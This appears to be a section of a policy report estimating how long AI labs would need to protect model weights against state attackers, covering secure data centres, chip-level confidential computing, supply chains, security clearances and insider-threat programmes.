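| Case | Kind of work | Start | Latest known state | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-171 at US defence contractors | Retrofit | Deadline at the end of 2017 | Mostly self-reported, November 2026 | Almost 9 years past the deadline, unfinished |
| CMMC, the checks on SP 800-171 | New inspection system | 2019 | Outside assessments suspended, November 2026 | 7 years, unfinished |
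| Pentagon zero trust, target level | Retrofit | November 2022 | 14 per cent in February 2025 | Almost 5 years planned |
| Pentagon zero trust, advanced level | Retrofit | November 2022 | Due in fiscal 2032 | Almost 10 years planned |
| FedRAMP High, one cloud service | Assessment and repairs | When the provider begins preparing | Varies by provider | Commonly 1 to 1.5 years |
| Amazon's cloud for US intelligence | New construction | Early 2013 | In service since summer 2014 | About 1.5 years |
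| Google's BeyondCorp | Retrofit | About 2011 | Mostly done between 2017 and 2020 | 6 to 9 years, with exceptions left in 2023 |
| Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative | Retrofit | November 2023 | Three objectives at their target, July 2026 | 2 years 8 months, unfinished |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | Retrofit | September 2023 | Active since May 2025 | 20 months, with work left over |

### How far the comparisons apply to an AI lab

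The longest government times transfer worst, because they describe many organisations at once. A programme for 80,000 contractors or the Pentagon's 58 components finishes when the last of them does. Suppose that each of the 58 has a 95 per cent chance of being on time and that the chances are independent. The chance that all of them are on time is

$$0.95^{58} \approx 0.05$$

The department as a whole would then almost certainly miss its deadline even though nearly every component met it. A lab is one organisation, and its chief executive can overrule a team that is delaying the work. It still has a smaller version of the same problem, because it has to secure every copy of the weights.

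Labs are also younger, which should shorten the search for forgotten machines. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and has nothing like the twenty-year-old login system that left Microsoft vulnerable.

A lab's systems change faster, however, which may offset some of the time it saves by being young. A CMMC certificate is valid for three years, which makes sense for a workshop whose network changes little in that time. A lab may replace its main training cluster and much of its research software in less than three years. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, described compliance as a "point in time check", and for a lab the check would go out of date sooner.

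Standards that officials wrote for offices also fit training clusters poorly. Davies said that CMMC had not addressed how to make a manufacturing line resilient, and the Pentagon allows its operational technology three more years than its ordinary computers to reach the zero-trust target. A cluster of thousands of AI chips is more like a manufacturing line than an office, because it is specialised, expensive to stop, and full of components that standard security products don't support.

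The attackers would also be more determined. US intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that state hackers target defence contractors, but each contractor is one target among thousands, and SP 800-171 protects only unclassified information. A lab with a leading model could be one of a state's top few targets. None of the times in the table is therefore a fair estimate for SL4 or SL5.

Public records also overrepresent long programmes, because auditors write about projects in trouble. GAO, for example, examined the security of defence contractors in 2012, 2015, 2021 and 2026. Amazon's cloud for the intelligence agencies was built quickly, and the public record of it is little more than a lawsuit and an opening date. Other quick projects have probably left no public record, which makes the typical time look longer than it is. Several of the long programmes are unfinished, though, so their times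 so far are minimums, which partly offsets this bias. Secret projects that failed would also be missing from the record.

Weak enforcement explains more of the contractors' delay than any of this. In November 2026 the Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with two aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, over allegations that included missing security plans and inaccurate self-assessments (The Legal 500, *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors*, 2026). The allegations cover a period that began in January 2018, the month after the deadline and almost nine years before the settlement. A company weighing the cost of complying against the chance of punishment could reasonably have waited.

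Contractors' reaction to the pause suggests that the deadline was not their only reason to get certified. Redspin, a company that carries out the outside assessments, surveyed contractors in summer 2026. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 21.9 per cent had delayed certification or slowed down considerably, while 78.2 per cent were carrying on or already had their certificate. Many of those who carried on still had customers that required certification, since only 10.6 per cent of subcontractors said the large companies they supply had paused their own requirements.

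An AI lab has no such customer for SL4 or SL5, and no law sets a deadline. It grades itself, as the contractors did, and its leaders can postpone the work when they need the engineers for a product launch. The contractors' record is therefore reasonable evidence of how long a lab might delay, though it is little help in estimating how fast a lab could work if someone were checking.

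## Which buildings, chips and supplies must be ordered years ahead?

A lab can rewrite neglected access rules in months once its leaders insist, but adding a shielded building or a security feature missing from its chips takes longer because builders, utilities and chip makers need years to deliver. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues focused their SL5 draft on measures that a lab must plan years in advance, such as constructing facilities, buying hardware and developing new capabilities, and left most of the others for later versions.

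The draft has 43 controls in ten families. All but one start from an entry in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security measures, and add what SL5 needs beyond it. The exception, an inventory of suppliers, comes from a separate government guide to supply-chain risk. Fourteen controls cover purchasing and suppliers, eleven deal wholly or partly with AI chips, and some do both. A later version will build on the Pentagon's rules for cloud services that hold Secret data.

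Thiergart and colleagues write that labs cannot retrofit these capabilities "on short notice when the need becomes urgent", but they don't say how many months any of the 43 would take. The claim is much more convincing for buildings and chips than for some other controls, where it is too strong. One of these requires two people to approve sensitive operations, which Anthropic already does for access to its weights. Another has staff renew their confidentiality agreements at least once a year.

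### A sealed network with smaller ones inside

In the draft, the design of the network determines which buildings the lab needs. A lab would train and use its most valuable models on a network with no connection to the outside. Within that network, "Weight Enclaves" hold the machines that need the weights to train a model, run it or study its inner workings. Code enters an enclave only after testing and signing, nobody may program interactively there, and hardware limits how much data can leave. To send out less data, the lab can strip a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. AI models can run their own experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments with looser rules about code.

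Each enclave has to fit in one building, and the lab must not connect two enclaves directly over a network. A lab that wants to spread a training run over several sites would have to either bring the chips and their electricity supply together in one place or carry data between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily deliveries as a speculative possibility. One terabyte a day averages about 12 megabytes a second, roughly the speed of a good home internet connection. More disks would carry more data, but each exchange would still take a day. The team is unsure whether a long-distance link can be made safe against a state, and the answer affects how many buildings a lab needs and how large they must be.

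Staff who use the sealed network from another city, such as San Francisco, need rooms built to the same standard as the data centre. The line between the sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

A lab must hold training data and other outside material in a physically separate staging area until it has screened them for hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect data doctored by a skilled attacker. A lab could therefore finish the staging area years before it has a reliable way to screen the material.

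### Building to the rules for a SCIF

For buildings, the draft borrows from ICD 705, the directive on SCIFs (rooms and buildings accredited for the US government's most sensitive intelligence). The draft divides a site into Red Zones, which contain every machine with a network path to the protected models, and Black Zones, which have no such path.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a shell without gaps that muffles conversation. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must not open and must block light and radio signals. Every pipe, duct and cable for cooling, power or fire suppression must pass through the shell without breaking its seal. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned, and sensors cover every entrance and the space inside.

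Guards have to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if secrets are locked in approved containers, and within five if the secrets are stored in the open. A running server is closer to open storage, because the lab can't lock it in a safe overnight. A remote site with cheap land and power would therefore need its own guards.

The most specialised construction work concerns TEMPEST, the government's term for protection against signals that equipment gives off unintentionally. A spy with a good antenna, or access to the power line, may be able to reconstruct secrets from them. The draft asks for radio shielding around the Red Zone and separate conditioning of its power supply, designed into the building as far as possible. It also wants shielded racks for the systems that process protected models. These racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels over frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.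 Decibels are logarithmic, so the fraction of the signal's power that gets out is

$$\frac{P_{\text{out}}}{P_{\text{in}}} = 10^{-100/10} = 10^{-10}$$

or one part in ten billion.

Training uses the weights on every chip, so this rule covers every rack in a training cluster. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) puts the power draw of OpenAI and Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, at about 295 megawatts. At 100 kilowatts a rack, a cluster of that size would need nearly 3,000 shielded racks, each with openings for power, cooling and data. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, and a weaker requirement would make them easier to produce.

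A lab that worries only about theft of weights may also need to follow fewer building rules. The draft applies a subset of ICD 705 that depends on whether the lab also wants to prevent sabotage and the theft of research ideas. Soundproofing matters a great deal for protecting ideas, which an eavesdropper can overhear, but much less for protecting weights, which are too large to leak through speech.

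An official must approve the design of a government SCIF before construction begins and accredit the finished space before anyone uses it for secrets. Under the SL5 draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the space. This removes the wait for an official, but Thiergart and colleagues question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The lab has the same temptation to be lenient as the defence contractors who scored themselves.

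They give no construction time for a Red Zone. The nearest comparison is Amazon's isolated cloud for the US intelligence agencies, which took about a year and a half, but Amazon didn't have to find hundreds of megawatts of power for one site.

### How long an ordinary AI data centre takes

A secure site can hardly open sooner than an ordinary one of the same size. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that an average US project takes two years from approval to first operation, but some are faster. The first phase at Abilene was running about 16 months after construction began, and Amazon's large site for Anthropic in Indiana had nearly 500 megawatts of capacity within 18 months. In Indiana, the companies worked on construction and the air-quality permit at the same time. Abilene got its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying.

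At the average of two years from approval to first operation, a lab that won approval at the end of 2026 would start its first machines at the end of 2028, already inside the SL5 Task Force's target window. That leaves little time to fix shielding that fails a test. The two years also exclude the time needed to find a site and design a kind of building that no architect has drawn before.

The wait for power often determines when a data centre can open. Connecting a new project to the grid takes two to three years in Texas and typically five to seven elsewhere in the United States. Texas is faster because it lets generators connect before all the transmission upgrades are finished. Developers now expect to generate power on site at about 30 per cent of planned US data centres, according to an analysis that Carnegie cites. This avoids the wait for the grid but can lead to a wait for equipment.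 *Special Compute Zones*, from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, is sold out beyond 2030. Transformers and circuit breakers can also cause delays. Solar panels with batteries arrive sooner but need a lot of land.

Carnegie sees most of these delays as policy choices that governments could reverse, and it wants governments to speed up approvals. The fast projects support its view on permit delays. But changing the law wouldn't free up turbines that manufacturers have already promised to other buyers.

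Security can make the power problem worse. An enclave can't extend across several sites, so a lab can't piece together 100 megawatts from different places. It needs one large connection at a single site, and such sites are scarcer.

### Why a finished shell is hard to convert

A lab that bought an older data centre to save time would have to replace much of its power and cooling system before starting on security. Help Net Security reports that racks of AI chips draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, and that any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. Older data centres can't run such equipment without being rebuilt.

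The SCIF rules then require a sealed shell around that machinery. In a new building, engineers can decide early where the pipes and cables enter and keep the number of openings small. In a finished hall, the openings are already where the previous owner needed them, and workers may have to move equipment to reach the walls behind it. If the lab is already using the hall, it also has to switch off its chips during the work. Thiergart and colleagues also want fences and controlled areas around the Red Zones, but a site beside a public road may not have the space.

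*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that security "can't be bolted on later" and that a secure national AI project needs a new data centre. It draws on more than 100 interviews, including with executives of data centre construction companies. Its advice is for a national project, though, and starting afresh would look less attractive to a lab paying for its own buildings. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report with input from 21 experts, makes the narrower claim that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the outset, but only "sometimes necessary" to include then.

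Companies can turn an office into a SCIF by building a sealed room inside it, and a lab could do the same for its researchers. The SL5 draft treats a shielded rack partly as a second barrier inside a shielded building, so a lab that accepted somewhat less than SL5 could install the racks in an unshielded hall. Nevo proposes that the government examine existing public and commercial sites for possible conversion before it builds new ones.

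Companies are building more data centres that would need conversion. IAPS notes that AI data centre operators in the United States raised their spending on physical assets by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and that the new sites are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. A lab will later have to retrofit any hall finished without a sealed shell, or stop using it for its most valuable models.

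### How a chip can keep the weights from its own computer

An AI chip, or accelerator, sits in a server whose main processor gives it work. Normally that host computer can read the chip's memory, so a hacker who controls the host can copy the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. In the form that Thiergart and colleagues want for SL5, it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip, for instance by burning it into tiny fuses. The key proves the chip's identity, and the host can't read it.
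2. When the chip starts, it loads only control software that carries the manufacturer's signature, and it records what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this record with its key. The lab's systems check the signature and the record before they send any weights. This check is called attestation.
4. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip blocks the host from a region of its memory and only then decrypts the weights there.
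5. If a model is spread over many chips, they verify one another's identity and encrypt everything that passes between them.
6. The chip encrypts the results before the host regains access to that memory.

The chip still has to calculate with unencrypted numbers, so the compute cores and memory need protection against anyone who opens the device. The lab must also control which programs run. Thiergart and colleagues describe "composition attacks", in which a compromised host runs approved operations in a sequence that leaks the weights. The chip's control software could reject any sequence that isn't on an approved list. Alternatively, the lab could combine operations into larger blocks that its engineers have checked for leaks. This complicates its software but doesn't require the chip maker's help.

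The white paper on confidential inference that Irregular published with Anthropic covers keeping users' questions private from the cloud provider as well as protecting model weights. Anthropic says such a system can shield the user's data, the model or both. A cloud customer who wants privacy can usually accept a chip that isn't protected against someone with physical access, because they trust the provider to guard its building. A lab defending itself against a state needs a chip that is protected against physical access.

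### From the first protected chips to whole racks

RAND judged in mid-2024 that confidential computing, which Nvidia's Hopper generation had introduced to AI chips, was promising but not ready for production. In March 2026 the next generation, Blackwell, still fell short of the SL5 draft. Its memory isolation and its checks on code depended on a protected mode of the host's main processor, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to enforce both itself.

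In work published in October 2025, university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat the protected modes of leading processors and obtain the keys used to prove the processors are genuine. An attacker who does this can also undermine the protection of any AI chip that relies on the processor.

Nvidia announced its Vera Rubin generation in January 2026 as its first to offer confidential computing across a whole rack, covering the processors, the AI chips and the links between them. That is a large step in under two years, since a leading model runs on many chips at once and is exposed wherever a link between them is unprotected. But protecting the whole rack doesn't by itself stop an attacker who can touch the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how governments could use chips to enforce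 rules, found that confidential computing generally isn't designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks. The study also cites a proposal for tamper-proof enclosures whose designers admit that early versions may have to compromise on security.

Unlike a government that has to trust chips in someone else's hands, a lab can put its own chips behind guards, cameras and double doors, which makes a physical attack much harder. Building security and chip security can therefore partly substitute for each other, so a lab with a good Red Zone can tolerate a less secure chip for a few years.

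Guards don't help against a chip altered before delivery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging can affect an entire production run. Weak shielding inside the chip is another gap. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its electromagnetic emissions or power use, and that secret designs make this hard for independent researchers to study.

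### Waiting for the next generation

Security features have to be in a chip's design before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues say these features take years to develop, and that a lab cannot gain influence over a chip maker's plans retroactively.

The wait depends on two intervals. Let $L$ be the time between the moment the manufacturer settles a generation's features and the moment customers receive it, and let $G$ be the time between generations. A lab that asks for a new feature then waits for a time $W$ in the range

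$$L \le W \le L + G$$

The last three Nvidia generations came about two years apart. If Nvidia settles a chip's features three years before delivery (an illustrative figure), a requested feature would take three to five years to arrive, depending on when in the cycle the request is made. On that assumption, Nvidia had settled the features of any chip arriving by the end of 2028 before the SL5 draft came out in March 2026. A feature requested at the end of 2026 would arrive between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

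The wait may be shorter. Chip companies took part in the Task Force's workshops and may have heard what it wanted long before the draft. Manufacturers can also use control software to change some behaviour later, such as which sequences of operations a chip accepts, though they can't add a tamper sensor or a protected key store that way. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

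Labs also have limited bargaining power because only a few companies make the key AI hardware, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). If a security feature takes up space on the chip or slows it down, the manufacturer loses sales to customers who don't need it. Google designs its own AI chips, so it can decide for itself whether to add such features, but it still has to wait for its next generation of chips. The SL5 draft requires the lab to test a sample of chips when they arrive to check that the protections work.

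### Parts from few suppliers and from the wrong places

Supplies carry two risks, that a part may come from only one company and that a hostile government may have tampered with it. Harris and Harris write that American AI data centres rely on Chinese manufacturing for key components, many of which could be compromised for spying or sabotage. Most AI chips are also made and packaged in Taiwan. Harris and Harris expect that bringing these supply chains to the United States "will take years". IAPS agrees that data centres depend on some Chinese components, and says attackers could tamper with cables, cooling and power equipment before installation. It warns that products from elsewhere can be compromised too.

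Neither IAPS nor Nevo gives a lead time in years, and the evidence on individual parts is thin. IAPS recommends that governments "comprehensively map these dependencies", and Nevo wants a programme to track components from manufacture to installation, find those with a single source and price the alternatives. Both proposals imply that nobody had a complete map at the time. Without one, a lab doesn't know whether replacing its riskiest parts would take months or years.

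The SL5 draft tells labs to use several suppliers for critical components where the market allows it. This protects against shortages but doesn't always protect against tampering. Suppose that each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With the two encryption devices in series, a thief needs to beat both, so the risk is

$$0.05^2 = 0.0025$$

or a quarter of one per cent. But if a lab buys half its servers from each of two companies, and one bad server is enough for the thief, the risk is

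$$1 - 0.95^2 \approx 0.098$$

which is almost twice that of a single supplier. A second source improves security only where the two products check or back up each other. Elsewhere a lab may do better to choose one supplier and inspect it thoroughly.

The draft relies heavily on inspection. Labs should X-ray critical parts, test them electrically, watch for counterfeits and repeat some checks after installation. They should write their security rules into supplier contracts that also bind the suppliers' own suppliers, down to the fourth and fifth tier. If no supplier is acceptable, the lab has to develop the component itself.

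The US government's Trusted Foundry programme supplies chips from vetted manufacturers, and the NSA certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than commercial ones. A private company generally needs a government contract to use either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly conclude that some measures to protect research ideas from the most capable states may need government support and "years of preparation".

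Moving production would take more than a subsidy. Carnegie advises governments to first find out whether a shortage comes from a lack of investment or from a lack of skilled people or materials, since money directly solves only a lack of investment. The US government could also use the Defense Production Act to put a lab's orders ahead of other customers' orders, but this wouldn't increase the total supply. Nevo suggests holding reserves of critical AI components, similar to the national petroleum reserve. A lab could do this on a small scale by buying and inspecting spare parts early, though AI chips, unlike oil, go out of date quickly.

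### Which delays money can shorten

| Item | Does money shorten it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Planning approval and permits | Partly | A lab can pay for a better-prepared site in a faster state, but officials still decide |
| Electricity | Partly | On-site generation avoids the grid queue, but turbines have their own |
| Shielded building | Partly | More crews work faster, but they can't test the shield until it is closed |
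| Government accreditation | Unchanged | It depends on an official, though the SL5 draft lets labs certify themselves |
| Converting an existing hall | Partly | A lab can buy spare chips to use during the work, but can't move a badly placed site |
| Interlocking doors, alarms, commercial encryption devices | Yes | Companies already sell them |
| Shielded racks for AI chips | Partly | The specification is old, but thousands of liquid-cooled racks would be an unusual order |
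| Security feature missing from a chip | Unchanged for that generation | The manufacturer has already fixed the design |
| Software that blocks harmful sequences of operations | Partly | The lab can hire engineers, but they still have to check every block of code |
| Inspecting delivered parts | Yes | The lab can buy equipment and hire laboratories |
| Replacing Chinese-made components | Partly | Other sources exist for some parts, and others need new factories |
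| Making and packaging chips outside Taiwan | Partly | A single lab can't pay for an industry, and factories also need trained staff |
| Trusted Foundry chips, NSA-certified encryption | Unchanged | Access depends on a government contract |

The site that only runs finished models needs fewer chips and less power, so it avoids several of these orders. RAND considers such a site feasible with proven technology.

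### Ordering before the rules are settled

A lab that orders in 2026 must do so without a finished standard. The Foundation for American Innovation found in February 2026 that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. For example, they rarely recommend adequate protection against emitted signals outside classified settings, and they don't treat checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, as critical assets.

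Drafts are now circulating. The agenda for a July workshop run by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists presentations by Thiergart on the SL5 overlay, RAND on a standard for SL3, and NIST's own AI centre on a framework for data centres. NIST also published a draft on AI data centres that month, with a security gap analysis and basic recommendations. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says that the guidance is voluntary for private companies but could later be included in government contracts. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026.

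Rules about where equipment may come from are also unsettled. In June 2026 the United States had no final supply-chain rule specifically for data centres, according to PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development*. The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers to establish where equipment was made and who can control it before buying it. If a new rule came in, a lab that had skipped this check could have to remove a cooling system it had already installed.

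In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether an enclave needs its own racks, its own room or its own building, or how far Red Zones at different places must separate their power and cooling. An architect can't finish the floor plan without those answers. A lab could wait for the next version and lose perhaps a year, or assume the strictest answers and pay for walls it may not need. Assuming the strictest answers is better for a lab that seriously expects to need SL5, because extra walls in a new building are likely to be much cheaper than opening up a finished one.

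## How long do vetting, hiring and security testing take?

A lab can't rely on a finished Red Zone until it has trusted staff inside, specialists who can defend it and test results showing that the defences work. The lab can't order these from a supplier, because government officials decide who gets a clearance, experienced defenders already have jobs, and testers can only attack protections that have been built.

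### What a Top Secret clearance involves

RAND benchmarks SL5 against the protection the US government gives Top Secret intelligence, which people may see only with a security clearance. An applicant fills in a long form about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and debts. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then decides whether to trust the applicant. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, some agencies add a polygraph and a psychological or medical examination. The process can start only after a conditional job offer and takes nine to twelve months on average.

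Lab employees are more like the staff of government contractors than like intelligence officers. The trade site ClearanceJobs reports that in 2026 contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. Preparing the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the adjudicator's decision 126. Hiring more investigators would therefore speed up only the investigation, which is about 40% of the wait.

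Other official figures are much lower. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, covers "high-risk" cases, including Top Secret clearances.

| What the figure measures | Average | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|
| First Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee, 2026 | 243 days | All |
| High-risk cases across the government, start to finish, January to March 2026 | 148 days | Fastest 90 per cent |
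| Investigation of high-risk cases alone, April to June 2026 | 82 days | All |
| Preliminary decision that lets someone start work, April to June 2026 | 24 days | Those that agencies reported |
| Whole process at an intelligence agency | 9 to 12 months | All steps, though some agencies skip a few |

The 148-day figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that it also includes many military recruits, whose cases differ from those of contractors. The 243-day figure is the better guide for a lab.

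The time taken to investigate the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk cases fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 days in the spring of 2026. Until then, clearances had been taking longer since fiscal 2022, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress. The improvement may not last, because the backlog of cases is growing again. The Performance Accountability Council's main report puts it at 121,000 cases, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts it at more than 152,000 for the same quarter.

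Such discrepancies are common. Jones reports in *DCSA Processing Times*, on a job board for people with clearances, that GAO found 36 of 42 official timing statistics inaccurate, a third of them by 20 per cent or more. GAO chose the agencies deliberately, so the error rate doesn't apply to the whole government, and agencies say they have since corrected the main mistake. A lab should still treat 243 days as a rough figure.

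The agency that runs most background checks says AI is cutting them from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official there described AI making very small decisions and passing the result to a human. This could shorten the investigation, but contractors now wait longest for the clearance decision that follows.

Public spending has not reliably sped up vetting reform. The Pentagon began building a new background-check system in 2016 and expected to finish it in 2019. By the end of fiscal 2024 it had spent $2.4 billion on that system and the old ones it was meant to replace, and it plans to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. The wider vetting reform began in 2018 and was due to finish in 2026, but officials have delayed it to 2028. Czyz also found that the system's managers had not worked out its critical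 path, the chain of tasks that determines when the whole project can finish.

### Why a lab cannot clear its staff in advance

A lab that wants the option of SL5 should start its slow steps early, but the clearance rules make this difficult. National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains that a company can't nominate itself for access to classified information. A government agency or cleared contractor has to sponsor it for a specific contract that requires the access. Officials then examine the company's owners and investors for foreign influence, which could be awkward for a lab with foreign shareholders.

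Once a company has a sponsor, it may request clearances only for the minimum number of people it needs. A lab would want a "cache of cleared employees", but Jones cites a federal rule against building one up. Some labs have defence contracts, but a contract to supply a chatbot to the Pentagon wouldn't justify clearing everyone who trains the next model.

The harder obstacle is citizenship. The government grants clearances only to US citizens, apart from limited exceptions for foreigners with rare skills. The temporary permission that lets contractors' employees start work during the investigation also excludes non-citizens. In *Security*, Thiergart said that an extremely high proportion of technical staff at AI companies are not US citizens and that some of them may be irreplaceable in their positions. She called her numbers informal, and her one example was a guess at how many of xAI's technical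 staff were East Asian, which is weak evidence of how many were citizens.

Staff could become citizens first, but by October 2026 the average wait for a decision on a citizenship application had reached nearly 13 months, according to Hindustan Times' *US citizenship approvals plunge 72%; with staggering 13-month average wait time* (2026). Adding 243 days for the clearance brings the total to about 21 months. Most applicants must also have held a green card for five years before they apply, so a researcher on a work visa couldn't realistically get a clearance within any of the schedules proposed for SL5.

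Thiergart considers US clearance "too slow to be workable for the AI industry". The citizenship rule is a stronger reason for her view than the waiting time. An eight-month wait is short compared with the two years an average data centre takes, and a lab needs to vet only the people who will work near the weights, a group that RAND's caps on access keep small. If they all applied on the same day, the lab would wait only as long as the slowest application took. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that many applicants for Top Secret still wait six months to a year, or longer. The wait does more harm to a lab that keeps hiring, because each new researcher would spend most of the first year unable to do the job.

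### Screening people without a clearance

Nevo proposes that CISA and the agency that handles clearances develop a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. The process would have to balance security against hiring speed and might require changes to employment law. He cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. Before giving someone unescorted access to a US nuclear plant, the operator must check their identity, employment, credit history and character, assess them psychologically and send their fingerprints to the FBI. Supervisors then keep watching for changes in the person's behaviour. Foreigners can qualify if the operator confirms their immigration status.

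Congress passed a law that lets nuclear operators use FBI records to vet staff. An AI lab has no such right, and would probably need Congress to pass a similar law before it could copy this, the most useful part of the nuclear vetting scheme. Until then, it can hire a private firm to verify degrees and search court records, which is quick if the lab pays enough. The firm can't find out whether an intelligence agency already suspects the candidate.

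For their highest level of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for staff with clearances "or an equivalent verification process". They don't specify what would count as equivalent, and no official body has yet approved such a process for AI labs.

Neither route would catch everyone. A foreign intelligence service can approach an employee years after he has passed every check, and someone who was honest when hired may later fall into debt. Edward Snowden, who took a large number of files from the NSA in 2013, had a Top Secret clearance. Vetting makes it harder to plant a spy, but the lab still has to watch what people do with their access.

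### Insider-threat programmes after 2011

The US government's effort to monitor its own staff shows how slowly an insider-threat programme can mature. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, passed hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. In October 2011 President Obama ordered every agency with classified computer networks to set up a programme for detecting insiders who might leak or steal. The government issued minimum standards for these programmes 13 months later, in November 2012. Snowden's leaks followed in June 2013.

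In June 2015, three years and eight months after the order, GAO published an audit of six parts of the Defense Department. All six had begun their programmes and started training staff to recognise warning signs. Only three had established a baseline of how people ordinarily use their computers. Software needs this baseline to notice when an employee starts downloading far more than usual.

Defence contractors got their own requirement in May 2016 and had until the end of November to set up a programme. Six months was enough to appoint a manager, write a plan and begin training people. An effective programme also depends on supervisors who report what they see. In April 2023, more than eleven years after the order, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an airman with a Top Secret clearance who had posted classified documents in an online chat group. Air Force investigators found that members of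 his unit had known of several occasions when he looked at intelligence he didn't need, and had not fully reported them.

An AI lab could move faster than the Pentagon, because all its staff use the same few systems and it can buy monitoring software at once. The software needs time to learn what normal work looks like, and must learn again when a research team changes its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend compulsory holidays and job rotations for labs that face state attackers, so that irregularities surface while the usual person is away. If each employee takes one such holiday a year, the lab needs a year to check everyone once.

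The government now checks the records of cleared staff continuously instead of every few years, and someone has to follow up the alerts. Czyz reports that these checks produced about 30,000 alerts a quarter in fiscal 2023 and over 100,000 in one quarter of 2025. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors complained to officials that nobody could tell them when an open case would close. An employee with an unresolved alert may keep his job but be unable to move to a new project. A lab can hire enough people to read the alerts, but it still has to interview the employees concerned and treat them fairly.

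### Specialists who know how states attack

RAND's SL4 benchmark includes a security team of about 100, at least ten of whom have experience with state-grade hacking groups. They mostly learn this work in intelligence agencies, the military and the few companies that investigate state intrusions. The expertise is divided into narrow fields. Of the 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, three knew how spies recruit people, three specialised in hardware security and one in attacks by radio. RAND chose a small group, so these numbers don't measure how many such people exist, but they show that even a well-connected institute may rely on a single person in some fields.

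The US military's experience suggests how long it takes to train such specialists from scratch. It began building the Cyber Mission Force, 133 teams that attack and defend computer networks, in 2013 and declared all of them fully operational in May 2018. GAO reported in 2019 that by November 2018 many of the teams no longer had enough trained people. Training for the most advanced operators takes a year or more, and GAO put its cost at $220,000 to $500,000 per person.

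A lab needs about ten such people rather than 133 teams, and it can hire them already trained. Five leading labs would need about 50 in total, few enough for high salaries to solve the problem, though the agencies they leave would suffer somewhat. Recruits from government have usually already passed a background investigation.

The rest of the team is easier to find but still takes time to hire. Anthropic's security staff grew from two part-timers to a few dozen in about two years, and RAND's staffing figure for SL4 is several times that. New people have to learn the lab's systems before they can defend them, which is difficult when those systems change every few months. Contractors can fill gaps while a lab recruits, but each one with access also has to be vetted, and RAND counts outside suppliers with access to information among the ways a thief can reach the weights.

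Skill at finding software flaws has become less scarce. In May 2025 Thiergart described how someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. She called this a milestone. Labs with the strongest models can use them to search their own code for flaws. The models are less help in recognising a spy or knowing how an intelligence service would try to recruit one of the lab's engineers.

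### Know-how that people carry in their heads

A lab can secure its model weights, which are files, but researchers carry some of the methods behind them in their memories and can reveal them in conversation. In a July 2026 report on such methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights. They cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months.

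Their main defence is to divide knowledge so that nobody has all of it. They define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which match the same attackers as RAND's levels for weights:

- At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- At ISL3, the lab sets up formal compartments with their own access lists, code words and confidentiality agreements.
- At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments. Staff may work remotely only from approved places, follow strict rules on foreign travel and report their relationships.
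- At ISL5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, all the work happens at approved sites, and staff may have to live there.

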